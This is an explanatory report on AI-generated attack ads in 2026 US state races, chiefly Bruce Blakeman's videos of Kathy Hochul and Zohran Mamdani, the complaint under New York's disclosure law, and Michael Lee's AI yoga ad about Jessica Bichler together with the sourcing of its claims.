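Hochul and Mamdani had a real and very public alliance. Republicans elsewhere who paired their opponents with Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez often had to use AI to create both the picture and the suggestion of a close relationship.

Hochul endorsed Mamdani for mayor on September 14, 2025. *Days after calling herself a ‘staunch capitalist’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) notes that she used that phrase shortly before meeting with Mamdani, a democratic socialist. By January, Fortune (2026) was describing her as a potential steward of his plans to make the city more affordable, with child care as one area of cooperation. The alliance also helped her court the party's progressives, which she was doing partly to hold off her lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, who was challenging her in the Democratic primary.

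Mamdani endorsed Hochul in February 2026. Blakeman immediately called the endorsement a "backroom deal" to advance a "socialist agenda", according to 710 WOR's *Blakeman Blasts Hochul-Mamdani Alliance As "Backroom Deal" In NY Race* (2026). He didn't say what Hochul had promised, but said working people would pay for "whatever deal was made".

The AI videos illustrated this accusation. Hochul called herself a capitalist, but Blakeman wanted voters to see her as a socialist's partner. Showing her with Mamdani also let Blakeman campaign against the mayor, who wasn't on the ballot, and make Hochul share the blame for Mamdani's politics. In turn, the *South Park* video gave Mamdani half the blame for utility costs, although state regulators, not the mayor, approve utility rates.

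Hochul and Mamdani were allies who had campaigned and governed together in public, so Blakeman could have illustrated their alliance with news photographs. But those would have shown two politicians talking about things like child care, which many voters like. His campaign instead used AI to show them as thieves, gamblers or plotters, which misrepresented the nature of their alliance.

Hochul's side evidently thought the association could help her as well as hurt her. On October 15, less than three weeks before the election, Mamdani released an ad in which he called Hochul "the real deal for New Yorkers" and Blakeman "a bad apple". 710 WOR's *Mamdani Backs Hochul With New Campaign Ad* (2026) describes it as a television ad that promoted their work together on affordability and criticized Blakeman over Medicaid cuts, immigration enforcement and child care. The ad's release coincided with an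 event in East New York, Brooklyn, where the two appeared together. Mamdani also posted a video with this message to his followers, who numbered 12.5 million on Instagram, 3.7 million on TikTok and 1.3 million on X, according to Clukey.

In the posted video, Mayor Mamdani said that Blakeman would rather give health care money to ICE, the federal immigration agency, "so they can kidnap your friends, family and neighbors". Like the AI Hochul's line about the subway, this attributes to an opponent a motive they would certainly reject. But Mamdani said it as himself, so nobody could mistake it for Blakeman's own statement.

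Blakeman replied that Hochul and Mamdani couldn't be trusted and attacked them over taxes and utility costs. He also said he supported universal child care but questioned whether the state should fund it for parents who don't work. Unlike most of the AI videos, that reply dealt with an actual disagreement between the two sides.

### Who made the videos, and at what cost

At least some of the videos came from a volunteer. Campbell identified the maker of the basketball video as Walter Shub, a 40-year-old software engineer from Rockland County, north of New York City. Shub had made several others that Blakeman's accounts shared that spring. He said he made them in his spare time and didn't seek payment. Spanodemos confirmed that Shub was a volunteer and spoke of the campaign's growing "digital army".

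In July she gave Newsday a slightly different account, saying that "the Blakeman campaign team has created these videos" in partnership with its "digital network". The two statements could both be true if staff made some videos and volunteers made others. It is unclear who made the July 7 ad or the drug commercial.

The campaign doesn't appear to have said what any of the ads cost. Shub worked for free, and he said campaigns don't have $300 million to spend on ten-second videos. In the complaint, Jay Jacobs, the Democratic chair, alleged that Blakeman was paying for the ads with public matching funds, which the state gives candidates to supplement small donations. The allegation can't apply to Shub's time if he worked for free, but it could apply to anything produced by the campaign's staff or contractors.

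Spending reports may not settle the question. Clukey explains that New York campaigns often pay a media buyer who handles everything from television ads to social media posts, so the people who end up with the money don't necessarily appear in the reports. The largest payment Clukey describes is nearly $250,000 for "campaign consulting" to the event-planning business of Ilysa Steinberg, an Instagram personality who had posted in support of Blakeman. Clukey doesn't connect the payment to the AI videos.

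Cost was probably one of the attractions, though Blakeman wasn't especially short of money. City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* (2026) reports that he had received millions in matching funds. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, told Newsday that trailing candidates have less to lose from new techniques and often have less money for conventional ads. Blakeman trailed Hochul by 49 percent to 39 in one Siena poll of likely voters. Benji Federman, a Republican county chair, told the public broadcaster WSKG (2026) that the technology helps candidates who can't afford the usual services.

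The campaign posted the videos on its social media accounts, and it isn't clear whether any also ran on television. If the campaign never paid to place them, the Wesleyan Media Project's spending totals don't include them.

Free posts can still reach many people. Michael Dawidziak, a veteran Republican strategist, told Clukey that more people now see ads on social media than on television. News coverage also helps, and Shub said he didn't mind when reporters picked apart the glitches in his work, since it only brought more viewers. The New York television station ABC7 showed the ads to voters on the street to get their reactions, so at least a few people saw Blakeman's videos because of the controversy about them.

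### Humor or lying

Cruz reports that Blakeman defended the ads in August by saying, "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny — so what's your problem? Get a life." In July, he had told ABC7 New York that campaigns had used comedy since George Washington's time and that a candidate in such a large state had to use "every tool in the toolbox" (*Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads*, 2026).

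By then Hochul's campaign had stopped joking about the videos. It nicknamed Blakeman "Fakeman" and said he was "straight up lying to New Yorkers". It said it didn't need AI to tell voters about his record, and accused him of raising property taxes, letting violent crime reach "decade highs" and running "an armed MAGA militia", a very hostile description of a Nassau County program to recruit armed civilians as emergency deputies.

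The two campaigns were partly arguing about different things. Blakeman was defending the pictures, and for most of the videos he had a good case, since few people will believe the bank robbery or the dunk happened. But as Loge told City & State, "the means of deception matters less than the deception itself", and knowing that a scene is fake doesn't help a viewer decide whether Hochul ended cash bail.

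"Everybody knows" was also too strong. Kylie Berg, one of the voters ABC7 interviewed, called the ads misleading because they made people think politicians held views they didn't hold. Marie Murray said the ads bothered her, but "everybody else is doing it". Their reactions don't show how many people the ads deceived, and both women knew they were looking at AI. The *South Park* video is stronger evidence against Blakeman, because its cloned voices and plausible lines could have misled even someone who got the joke.

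Shub had a stricter standard than the candidate. He told Campbell that he abhorred deepfakes, by which he meant videos intended to make viewers believe someone had said something they hadn't, and compared his own work to political cartoons. The basketball video easily meets that standard. The *South Park* video meets it only if its makers didn't intend to deceive viewers this way, and their intent is harder to establish than what an ordinary viewer would hear.

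Hochul was also open to criticism over her own use of AI. In January she proposed banning AI depictions of candidates in political ads within 90 days of an election, and WSKG reported in February that she was posting AI images of herself at the same time. The images showed her own likeness, presumably with her approval, so they were less inconsistent with her proposal than they might seem. Hughes reports that as of August her campaign had not used AI-generated figures in its ads.

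On the day Jacobs filed the complaint, Blakeman said he would keep using AI in his ads and suggested that Democrats objected "because it's so effective".

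## The complaint that Blakeman's ads broke New York's disclosure law

In a letter to the New York State Board of Elections on August 10, 2026, Jay Jacobs, chair of the state Democratic Party, accused Bruce Blakeman's campaign of repeatedly breaking the state's labeling rule. He wrote that "a myriad" of Blakeman's ads manipulated Hochul's image "to say and do things that she has not".

The passages of the letter that City & State and other outlets quoted don't name any videos. Jacobs relied on press coverage, writing that "according to the media" there was "no consistency" in the campaign's use of disclaimers. He was probably thinking of Newsday's July survey of the videos. By then, reporters had identified two without a label: the *South Park* cartoon from May and a June 13 video of Blakeman and Hochul at a Knicks game. Kovac found another, posted on the day of the complaint.

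This vagueness weakened the complaint. New York's rule applies to each video separately, and some of Blakeman's videos were much easier to defend than others. An investigator would have had to decide which ones to examine.

### Why Jacobs brought up matching funds

Jacobs also wrote that the Board couldn't let a campaign that flouted the law "pull down public matching funds in furtherance of this subversion". City & State reports that he asked both the Board and the Public Campaign Finance Board, which oversees the matching funds, to make sure campaigns used disclaimers consistently and didn't spend state money on unlawful ads.

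The two sides had been fighting over Blakeman's matching funds since the spring. PoliticsNY's *Blakeman sues state boards over campaign funds decision amid gubernatorial race* (2026) reports that the finance board, which had a Democratic majority, voted 4-3 that he was ineligible because his campaign had filed incorrect paperwork. He sued on April 8 and later received millions. In October the Democrats filed a separate complaint about his campaign finance reports. Hughes's *Democrats file complaint against Bruce Blakeman over campaign finance reports* (2026) quotes a Blakeman spokeswoman, who called it a continuation of their efforts to keep him from getting matching funds.

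That history partly supports the campaign's suspicion, but taxpayers have an interest in whether their money pays for unlawful ads. Jacobs also had a practical reason to bring up the funds, since the labeling rule sets no fine and the threat of losing public money would have put more pressure on Blakeman than the rule alone. But the rule doesn't make a campaign that breaks it ineligible for matching funds.

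### What the law requires

The rule is in section 14-106 of the state Election Law. Legislators added it in the 2024 budget and revised it later that year. Jacobs alleged, in the paraphrase by Hughes, that the law requires political communications that use AI to state so clearly. The actual rule is narrower, because it covers only "materially deceptive media". Under the text published by the legal website FindLaw, an image, video, recording or text has to meet three conditions to count as that:

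1. It looks or sounds so convincing that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from reality.
2. It depicts something that didn't happen, or significantly changes something that did.
3. Someone created or altered it with software, AI or other technological means.

An obviously unreal AI image therefore needs no label, while a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software may need one.

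Any person, campaign or organization that distributes such media in a political communication must disclose it if they have "actual knowledge that it is materially deceptive". This applies even if they didn't make the media or intend to deceive anyone, so Blakeman's campaign was responsible for labeling a volunteer's video once the campaign posted it.

The label must read "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" where appropriate. It doesn't have to mention AI. In visual media it must be easy to read, in the same language as the ad, and no smaller than any other text on screen. The law sets no rule for when the label must appear in a video or for how long. A label in the last few seconds, where many of Blakeman's videos had one, could therefore be enough if its wording and size were right. Audio, such as radio ads, must instead have a spoken label at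 the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes.

There are four exemptions:

- satire or parody
- news reports that make clear there are questions about whether the material is authentic
- stations and streaming services that are paid to run an ad, if they gave the buyer disclaimer requirements consistent with the law
- websites and publications that carry material supplied by someone else

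Only the exemption for satire and parody could help Blakeman. The law doesn't define either word. It exempts "materially deceptive media that constitutes satire or parody", so a video can qualify even if it is realistic enough to fool a reasonable person.

Only candidates whose voice or likeness appears in the media can sue under the rule. Hochul could have sued over Blakeman's videos, but Jacobs couldn't, and Mamdani probably couldn't either because he wasn't a candidate in 2026. A candidate who wins can get a court order against further distribution, plus reasonable court costs and lawyers' fees, but the rule doesn't provide for damages.

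Other people can complain to the Board, as Jacobs did. The state's Division of Election Law Enforcement oversees compliance. In July, Newsday asked the division whether it had investigated any violations of the rule and got no response.

### Attempts to change the law in 2026

In her January budget proposal, Hochul had tried to replace this approach with a ban on materially deceptive media about a person in the 90 days before an election, unless that person had agreed in writing. According to New York State's *Public Protection and General Government Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support*, the ban would have applied to people who distributed such media to influence the election and who knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was deceptive. The media would also have had to contain data identifying whoever created or modified it.

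The Democratic-controlled legislature dropped the proposal. In the final budget bill, reproduced in *Update State Budget Laws*, the part that had contained it reads "intentionally omitted". Hochul signed the bill on May 27, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The ban would not have affected Blakeman's campaign anyway, because it was to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Another bill followed on July 29, less than two weeks before the complaint. New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026) would ban materially deceptive media instead of requiring a label. Violators would pay up to $10,000 for each offense, plus three times what they spent making and promoting the media. The bill keeps the exemption for satire and parody, so Blakeman would have had the same main defense under it. The bill went to the Assembly's election law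 committee.

That bill also reprints the existing labeling rule, which matches the January text. Cole was still quoting the same rule in September, so the 2024 version was almost certainly the law throughout the campaign.

### Applying the law to two of the videos

The *South Park* cartoon and the video in which Blakeman dunks a basketball are good test cases because they differ in labeling and realism. The cartoon contained no label, although the campaign later added a "Made with AI" tag to the post on X. The dunk video, which Blakeman posted before the unlabeled Knicks video of June 13, had a small "AI" in the top right corner.

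| Legal question | *South Park* cartoon | Dunk video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could a reasonable person take it for reality? | Not the drawings, but probably the voices | Probably not |
| Did the scene happen? | No | No |
| Did its makers use AI or other software? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the campaign know it was deceptive? | It knew the voices were fake but called the video satire | It knew the game was fake but called the video satire |
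| Is it satire or parody? | Arguable | Almost certainly |
| Did it have the required label? | No | No, the wording was wrong |

The case against the cartoon depends on its cloned voices. The definition covers media that is "visually or audibly" indistinguishable from reality, so convincing voices can be enough even when the pictures are crude drawings. If a court found that a reasonable person could mistake the voices for real recordings, the cartoon would meet all three conditions.

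The campaign would then have needed the satire exemption. It could point out that the video imitated a famous satirical show and put two powerful politicians in front of an angry crowd. But Sarah Steiner, the election lawyer City & State interviewed, said a campaign can't simply call something controversial a parody. She considers a video misleading if only a discerning viewer would recognize it as fake.

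Steiner's objection is sensible as a view of what the law should do, but it fits the text less well. The exemption applies to media that already meets the definition of materially deceptive, so a video's potential to mislead can't be enough to rule out satire. A better argument against the cartoon is that its most important lines weren't exaggerated. A court could see the *South Park* style as just a way to present fabricated quotations. The outcome would be hard to predict, even though this was one of the stronger cases against Blakeman.

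If the cartoon needed a label, the tag on X probably wouldn't have met the requirement. Its wording differed from the law's and, as City & State pointed out, it wasn't in the video itself. Anyone who downloaded the video and shared it elsewhere would have shared it without the tag.

The dunk video is much easier to defend. A reasonable person would not believe that Blakeman leaped over the Manhattan district attorney to dunk a basketball, and Campbell also noticed that the game clock ran up instead of down. The video therefore probably didn't meet the definition, and if it did, it would very likely be exempt as satire, so it probably needed no label. If it had needed one, "AI" would not have been enough, because the law requires a specific sentence.

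Counting the videos with and without labels, as the press did and Jacobs implicitly did, is a poor way to count violations, because the presence or absence of a label does not by itself determine whether a video is lawful.

### Where "everybody knows it's AI" would matter

Blakeman answered the complaint the same day at a campaign stop in Queens. He said that the ads were funny and that everybody knew they were AI, and he accused the Democrats of "trying to cheat", according to Cruz. His spokeswoman, Madison Spanodemos, said Hochul was "begging Jay Jacobs to run interference" to distract from taxes and utility bills. Neither explained why some videos had labels and others didn't.

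Blakeman's reply wasn't a legal argument, but it would be relevant to whether a reasonable person could mistake a video for reality. He wouldn't have to prove that everybody knew the video wasn't real. Whether a video is materially deceptive wouldn't depend on a few viewers being fooled or a few recognizing that it was fake.

How much the reply would help depends on what the definition means by "indistinguishable from reality". In the July 7 ad, a lifelike AI Hochul confesses to bad motives. She may look and sound real, but viewers can tell from what she says that the speech is fake. The ad could meet the definition if only the realism of the images and sound matters, but it probably falls outside it if the test is whether a reasonable person would believe the whole scene.

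The words "visually or audibly" favor the first reading, as does the satire exemption, which would matter much less if the law never covered obvious jokes. The best argument for the second reading is that a reasonable person takes context into account, including how absurd the speech is. No court had settled the question, but the first reading seems a little more natural.

The reply would also support a claim to the satire exemption, because a joke that the audience recognizes is more likely to count as satire. That argument is stronger for the dunk video than for the cartoon, which uses cloned voices.

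On other points the reply wouldn't help Blakeman, and might even hurt him. It concedes that the videos were made with AI, doesn't dispute that the scenes never happened, and shows that he knew they were fake. He could still say he didn't know they were "materially deceptive", since he thought nobody would be fooled. That would be harder to argue about the cartoon after May, when City & State asked his campaign about the voices.

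A video that meets the law's definition and isn't exempt needs the required sentence, even if viewers already know AI was used. The campaign labeled many of its videos, but that doesn't prove it thought the law required labels. Spanodemos said in May that the campaign had labeled the cartoon voluntarily.

### No known ruling before the election

Neither the Board nor any court appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. The Board declined to comment the day Jacobs filed it. A month later, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) still described it as a request for an investigation. In the meantime, Blakeman had posted another AI ad, his spoof of a drug commercial.

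The absence of a ruling doesn't mean the Board cleared Blakeman. It may have been investigating without saying so, or it may have done nothing. The labeling rule sets no deadline for the Board to deal with such a complaint.

Hochul could have taken a faster route by asking a judge for an order to show cause, which would have required Blakeman's campaign to come to court at short notice and explain why the judge shouldn't grant her request. The law gives these cases priority on the court's calendar and speeds up proceedings before and during trial. The election was still 12 weeks away when Jacobs filed his complaint.

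The law also makes it easier than usual to get a temporary order before an election. A New York judge would normally consider whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm and which side would suffer more. Under the labeling rule, the judge must grant relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and there is a workable way to fix the violation before the vote.

Winning the case is harder. The candidate has to prove the use of materially deceptive media with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil suits require. To get a quick order against the cartoon, Hochul would have had to persuade a judge that she would probably meet that standard. The judge would also have had to consider the satire exemption, with no earlier ruling on this law for guidance.

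There is no sign that Hochul sued, and her campaign declined to comment on Jacobs's complaint. She might have decided against suing because a lawsuit would have brought the videos more attention. If she had lost, Blakeman could have said that a judge agreed they were satire. If she had won, he could probably have posted the same video again with "This video has been manipulated" written on it.

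## Michael Lee's ad showing Jessica Bichler as a contorted yoga teacher

In August 2026, Republican state senator Michael Lee released an ad in which an AI-generated likeness of his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler, teaches a yoga class and then twists into a physically impossible shape. Bichler owns a yoga business in Wilmington. She and Lee were competing for State Senate District 7, which covers most of New Hanover County. Lee put an AI label on the ad, although North Carolina had no law requiring one.

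Lee had a stronger caricature defence than Bruce Blakeman had for his *South Park* cartoon. The central image was physically impossible, the AI Bichler never spoke, and a label disclosed the use of AI. But a narrator also made two factual claims about Bichler, and Lee had much less to back those up.

### The yoga class

WHQR's *Sunday Edition*, a weekly newsletter from Wilmington's public radio station, has the fullest account of the ad. The AI Bichler leads two other people in basic stretches. "Some liberals lean to the left, some stretch all the way to woke," the narrator says, but "yoga instructor Jessica Bichler" is "totally bonkers".

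The likeness then twists into a cartoonish pose, with one leg curled around an arm. It sways with an expression that WHQR's columnist took for an attempt to look "bonkers". Meanwhile, the narrator claims that groups with extreme views support Bichler and that socialists recruited her. In another shot, the likeness strikes a gong, presumably as another joke about yoga.

The label reads, "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Lee, who had co-sponsored an unsuccessful 2023 bill to require such labels, told WHQR that he included it "because it's the right thing to do". But the wording is also part of the joke, since "You guessed it!" implies that viewers have already spotted the AI, and "silly" implies that the pictures shouldn't be taken seriously.

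The Committee to Elect Michael Lee paid for the ad, and Lee acknowledged that he had approved it. In his race against Democrat Andrew Barnhill a decade earlier, the state Republican Party paid for the attack ads, and Lee told the StarNews, a Wilmington newspaper, that he hadn't authorized them and had asked the party to stop. In Georgia, the makeup ads came from a super PAC rather than Mike Collins's campaign.

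Lee's campaign had used AI against Bichler before the video. She had already noticed AI images in his mailers and said she "honestly wasn't sure the person pictured was supposed to be me". A poor likeness is probably less upsetting for its target, but it can still mislead people who don't know what she looks like. Far fewer voters could picture Bichler, a first-time candidate for the state legislature, than Jon Ossoff or Kathy Hochul, so Lee's AI images may have been the first some voters saw of her.

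By August 28 the dispute had reached local television. WWAY's report, *N.C. Senate candidates clash over controversial campaign ad* (Alonso, 2026), described the race as heating up over the ad. WHQR's columnist heard from people who were amused, people who were outraged, and people who simply thought the ad was a new kind of campaign move for Wilmington. An Associated Press story from September 25, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), lists Bichler among its topics, along with Hochul, Zohran Mamdani and Abdul El-Sayed.

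### The Quaker group in a search result

The ad showed a short reference on screen for each claim, as attack ads commonly do. WHQR traced each reference to its source and asked Lee about it.

| Narrator's claim | Reference on screen | What was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bichler is "supported by groups who'd defund the police", free criminals and give "free healthcare to illegals" | "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26" | A screenshot of a web search result |
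| Bichler was "recruited to run by socialists" | "Strict Scrutiny, 2/16/26" | A podcast host's recommendation of Bichler |

The American Friends Service Committee is a Philadelphia nonprofit that Quakers founded more than a century ago. Its goals include "the abolition of prisons, jails, and detention centers", as well as legal services and humanitarian relief for migrants. The ad's phrase "let criminals walk free" is a hostile but recognizable description of prison abolition. WHQR quotes no goals about police budgets or free health care, although an organization that wants to abolish prisons may well want to spend less on police too.

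The word "supported" is a bigger problem. When WHQR asked Lee for his evidence, he sent the screenshot, which showed the committee's name above two links. One went to NGP VAN, a data platform that Democratic campaigns use, and the other to Bichler's January 27 launch party at a brewery in Wrightsville Beach. The "2/26" in the ad seems to be the date of the search, so anyone checking the claim would have been looking for a document that didn't exist.

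Bichler said the claim was completely false and suspected a glitch in the search results. That is plausible, because search engines often print a site's name above a result, and many organizations use the same companies to host their sign-up pages. If the committee, a Quaker charity, and Bichler's campaign both had pages on the same NGP VAN site, a search engine could have put the charity's name above the listing for her party at a brewery. Nobody has confirmed that this happened.

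Even if the search result was accurate, it didn't show that the committee had given Bichler money, endorsed her or worked for her. WHQR looked through her promotional materials and campaign finance records and found no other connection. The committee is a 501(c)(3), a type of tax-exempt organization that can't legally support or oppose candidates, so backing Bichler would have put its tax status at risk. The committee's national and North Carolina offices didn't respond to WHQR's repeated inquiries.

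WHQR's columnist called the claim "flimsy" and thought it was probably false. If anything, the claim is weaker than that, because the narrator says "groups" but the ad names only one, and the evidence for that one is a line of text that a search engine generated.

Even if the committee had supported Bichler, its support would have been weak evidence of her views, since candidates don't adopt every position their supporters hold. She told WHQR that she believed in "fully funding local law enforcement" and in giving the justice system what it needs to keep criminals behind bars, which is the opposite of what the ad implied about police and crime. She didn't comment on immigration, so her answer didn't address the health care part of the attack.

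### The podcast and the recruitment form

Lee had better evidence for at least half of the claim about socialists. *Strict Scrutiny*, a podcast about the Supreme Court and legal culture, belongs to Crooked Media, a progressive company that former Obama aides founded in 2017 and whose best-known show is *Pod Save America*. A year later the company set up Vote Save America, which backs progressive candidates and causes. Vote Save America is now a separate political action committee, but the two are still close.

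In the episode of February 16, 2026, co-host Kate Shaw recommended Bichler during a regular segment on the hosts' favorite things. Shaw said that Bichler was a listener and that the show had played a part in her decision to run. Bichler had heard about Vote Save America's candidate recruitment program on the show and "filled out an online form, not knowing where it would lead". Vote Save America also gave her campaign $6,800, the legal maximum, according to campaign finance records.

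"Recruited" is therefore defensible, because Bichler went through what Shaw herself called a recruitment program, run by Vote Save America. But the word suggests that someone picked Bichler out and persuaded her to run, whereas Shaw said Bichler heard about the program and applied. WHQR adds that the state Senate's Democratic caucus is also involved in the process, and that a big legislative campaign takes a lot more than an online form. The donation shows that Vote Save America backed Bichler once she was running, but it is little evidence of whose idea the campaign was.

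Lee's use of "socialists" has no comparable support. WHQR asked him whether he meant the word loosely, as some conservatives apply it to much of the left, or meant that Vote Save America was affiliated with the Democratic Socialists of America, the country's main socialist organization. He didn't answer. WHQR's columnist thought actual socialists would probably dislike the pragmatic, gradual politics of *Pod Save America*, whose hosts sometimes criticize socialists. When Blakeman tied Hochul to socialism, he could at least point to Mamdani, who calls himself a democratic socialist, whereas Lee was pointing to a media company started by people who had worked for Obama.

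Used loosely, the word is closer to an insult than to a checkable claim. WHQR notes, in fairness to Lee, that people also call center-right politicians "far right" when that isn't really accurate. But the narrator doesn't say which sense he means, and the date and source on screen make the whole phrase look researched. A viewer could easily conclude that a socialist organization had chosen Bichler, which the podcast segment doesn't support.

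Lee could have made an accurate version of this attack. A progressive group had helped bring Bichler into the race and given her the maximum donation, which some conservative and moderate voters would have held against her. Lee could also have named Vote Save America, which did support her. That example was probably less useful for the claim about defunding the police, because Lee's campaign would have needed to show that the group wanted to do so.

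### The letter, the forum and earlier fights over ads

Bichler sent Lee a cease-and-desist letter, which seems to have been mainly about the claim involving the Quaker group. She told WHQR that she had "never even heard of that group" before the ad and had sent the letter "to address those completely unfounded claims". Port City Daily, a local news outlet, first reported that she was pressing Lee for a retraction. Lee told the outlet that his team was "looking into it".

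The following week, Bichler told WHQR that she still hadn't had a response. WHQR wrote to Lee twice asking for anything else that connected her to the American Friends Service Committee. He sent the same screenshot again and didn't otherwise address the question, but said the ad in general "didn't deceive anyone".

Bichler had good reason to challenge the claim rather than the contortion, because a false statement of fact can be the basis for a defamation suit and no viewer would take the twisted leg as fact. A suit would still have been difficult. As a candidate, Bichler would have had to show that Lee knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and his team could say it had relied on the search result. That defense would be weaker for any broadcasts after her letter arrived.

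Lee had himself objected to an opponent's ads in 2022. He and his Democratic challenger, Marcia Morgan, spent more than $3 million between them that year, much of it on aggressive ads. Some of Morgan's ads accused Lee, a lawyer, of using his political position to benefit his clients, in particular by securing Wilmington's approval for The Avenue, a large development, over the objections of city planners. WHQR (2022) reported that Lee sued Morgan and asked the court to stop some of the ads, and that his lawyers sent cease-and-desist demands to television stations.

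That case ended in a settlement. Schachtman (2023) reported for WHQR that Morgan wrote that she regretted that her accusations "were not based in actual facts". Lee said he had sued over a "false and defamatory advertisement" to protect his reputation, defend his law firm and "set the record straight". He said the settlement included reimbursement for the cost of the lawsuit.

Two years after the Morgan race, Lee himself received a letter about attack ads, as WHQR's *Attorneys for state senate candidates Hill and Lee spar over attack ads* (2024) reports. Lawyers for Democrat David Hill demanded that Lee and the North Carolina Senate Majority Fund stop running attack ads on transgender issues. The lawyers called the ads false and defamatory, and a law firm for Lee and the fund replied that they were factual.

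Lee's response to Bichler was weaker than either side's position in those disputes. He neither offered new evidence for the claim, as someone confident in it might have, nor withdrew it. Morgan's accusation was more damaging, because it suggested corruption and concerned Lee's work as a lawyer. But Lee wanted the record corrected in 2022, and that is a good reason to take Bichler's letter seriously in 2026.

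Lee and Bichler met at a forum in Wilmington on September 3. *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad* (Smelser, 2026), another WWAY report, also lists data centers, transportation, film incentives and water transfers between river basins among the topics. Bichler connected two of these to the ad when she spoke to WHQR, accusing Lee of supporting the data centers that power AI over Wilmington's film workers. She said that instead of hiring a skilled local crew, he had "decided to buy AI slop".

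That is an argument about jobs, and a good line in a city with a film industry. WHQR's columnist doubted that Lee's critics would have liked the ad any better if he had staged it with actors, though that would have been more expensive. In PolitiFact's article on AI ads in the Texas Senate race, one interviewee said that such falsehoods would once have required "a full movie studio". A state legislative candidate would rarely have paid for that to make a single joke about yoga.

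### Lee's test: deception

When WHQR asked Lee whether an AI ad could go too far, he wrote that it could, but that the use of a computer wasn't what made the difference. "The line is deception," he wrote. He said nobody should use AI to make voters believe that a real person said or did something they hadn't. He argued that his own ad didn't cross this line because "no human body can be twisted like that", Bichler doesn't speak in it, and nobody would believe it showed a real event.

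This is a stricter standard than some other Republicans applied in 2026. The Collins campaign in Georgia said it would use any method the law permitted, and its video of Ossoff sneering at farmers would fail Lee's test. The salon pictures of Ossoff would probably fail too, because a manicure is physically possible. Blakeman's dunk over the Manhattan district attorney would pass.

Most of Lee's ad passes as well, and WHQR's columnist agreed that probably nobody who saw it thought it was real. The exception is the opening, where a yoga teacher leads two people through simple stretches. The scene is ordinary, and a gong wouldn't be out of place in a yoga studio, so a viewer could take it for real footage of Bichler until her leg started to curl. The mistake would do little harm, since Bichler runs a yoga business, but Lee's argument about the human body covers only the contortion. For the rest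 of the ad, he relied on the label and on how quickly the joke becomes obvious.

WHQR's columnist was more worried about later ads, because the AI likeness of Bichler was much closer to life than a cartoon or an old-fashioned doctored video, and the next one might show believable conduct or speech. The column contrasts Lee's ad with a 2024 AI-generated ad against Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. That ad had "horrible" graphics but was still fairly effective because it relied on inflammatory things Robinson had actually said.

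Better graphics wouldn't undermine Lee's defense of this ad, because a leg wound around an arm is impossible however well it is rendered. They matter more for plausible scenes, where a rendering flaw may be the only clue that the video is fake. *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election* (Sheppard, 2026), published in the North Carolina magazine The Assembly shortly before the election, says that people had feared convincing fakes but that the state mostly got the "weird, wild, or ham-handed", and Lee's ad fits that description.

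Lee's ad does worse on this test when it is applied to the narration. If deception is what matters, the sentence about groups that support Bichler is the worst part of the ad, because viewers can see that the contortion is fake but can't see that the on-screen reference leads to a search result. Lee limited his rule to the use of AI, and a human could have written the narrator's script. But he also said that a computer's involvement wasn't what mattered, and it's hard to see why a false picture of Bichler would be wrong and a false statement about her acceptable.

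### Bichler's objection: her likeness

Bichler objected to the pictures whether or not anyone believed them. She told WHQR it was "disconcerting" to see her likeness moving on screen. She found it "incredibly creepy" that Lee had the power to make "my body and my voice do absolutely anything that he chooses" and felt comfortable using that power. She called this the theft of a person's likeness "to build a fantasy about her" and said opposing it was "a defense of basic dignity".

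Some people told WHQR that the ad unfairly disparaged Bichler as a woman, a yoga instructor and the owner of a small business. Lee's answer that nobody would be fooled doesn't address this objection, because a person can feel humiliated by a video that everyone knows is fake, and this one was designed to make Bichler look physically ridiculous. The mockery of yoga targeted her livelihood and had little to do with her politics.

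Parts of Bichler's complaint go beyond what Lee did. The AI Bichler has no voice in the ad, so her remark about her voice concerns what the technology could do. She also said that anyone with something to say about her should have "the courage to say it without hiding behind a deepfake", but Lee's committee paid for the ad openly and he defended it under his own name. She asked for honesty about how a message was made, which the ad's label had already provided.

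Campaigns have long used unflattering photographs, awkward clips and ominous music against opponents, and cartoonists stretch and shrink politicians' bodies without permission. But Bichler and many of the people WHQR spoke to felt that making new images of a person with AI was different from distorting existing ones. WHQR's columnist felt the same and wondered whether the brain might process a realistic AI image differently from a cartoon.

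John Coleman, a lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, disagreed. He told WHQR that this would amount to treating the use of AI as "de facto defamation", and that the printing press, photography and radio had also made it easier to spread bad speech. His comparison applies less well to Bichler's complaint than to falsehoods, because those older technologies could spread falsehoods but didn't let a campaign make a lifelike moving copy of an opponent from a few pictures.

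Still, a general rule against using someone's likeness would be broad enough to rule out the Democratic video of Josh Gottheimer boxing Donald Trump and the ad about Robinson. WHQR's columnist couldn't recall anyone on either side worrying about the ethics of using Robinson's likeness in 2024. People may have become more sensitive as the technology improved, or they may mind less when they dislike the target. By WHQR's reading, a stalled bill in the state House would probably have covered Lee's ad, whether or not the ad fooled anyone.

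Lee's test protects voters from being misled, and the pictures of Bichler mostly pass it, but Bichler was asking what a campaign owes the person it depicts. A label doesn't help that person, and making the scene more absurd can make the humiliation worse even though it helps the ad pass Lee's test.

### Whether the claims were part of the joke

Viewers who know the pictures are a joke might reasonably wonder whether the claims are too. The narrator opens with puns about leaning and stretching, and "totally bonkers" is an insult rather than a medical claim. If the whole ad were like that, there would be little reason to fact-check it.

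But the two claims appear with sources and dates on screen, which campaigns don't usually include in satire. Lee also treated the claims as factual. When WHQR asked about the American Friends Service Committee, he sent what he considered evidence instead of saying that the line was satire. In his label, he called only the "video clips" silly. The label might have made the claims more believable to some viewers, since a sponsor who admits that the pictures are fake can seem honest about the rest.

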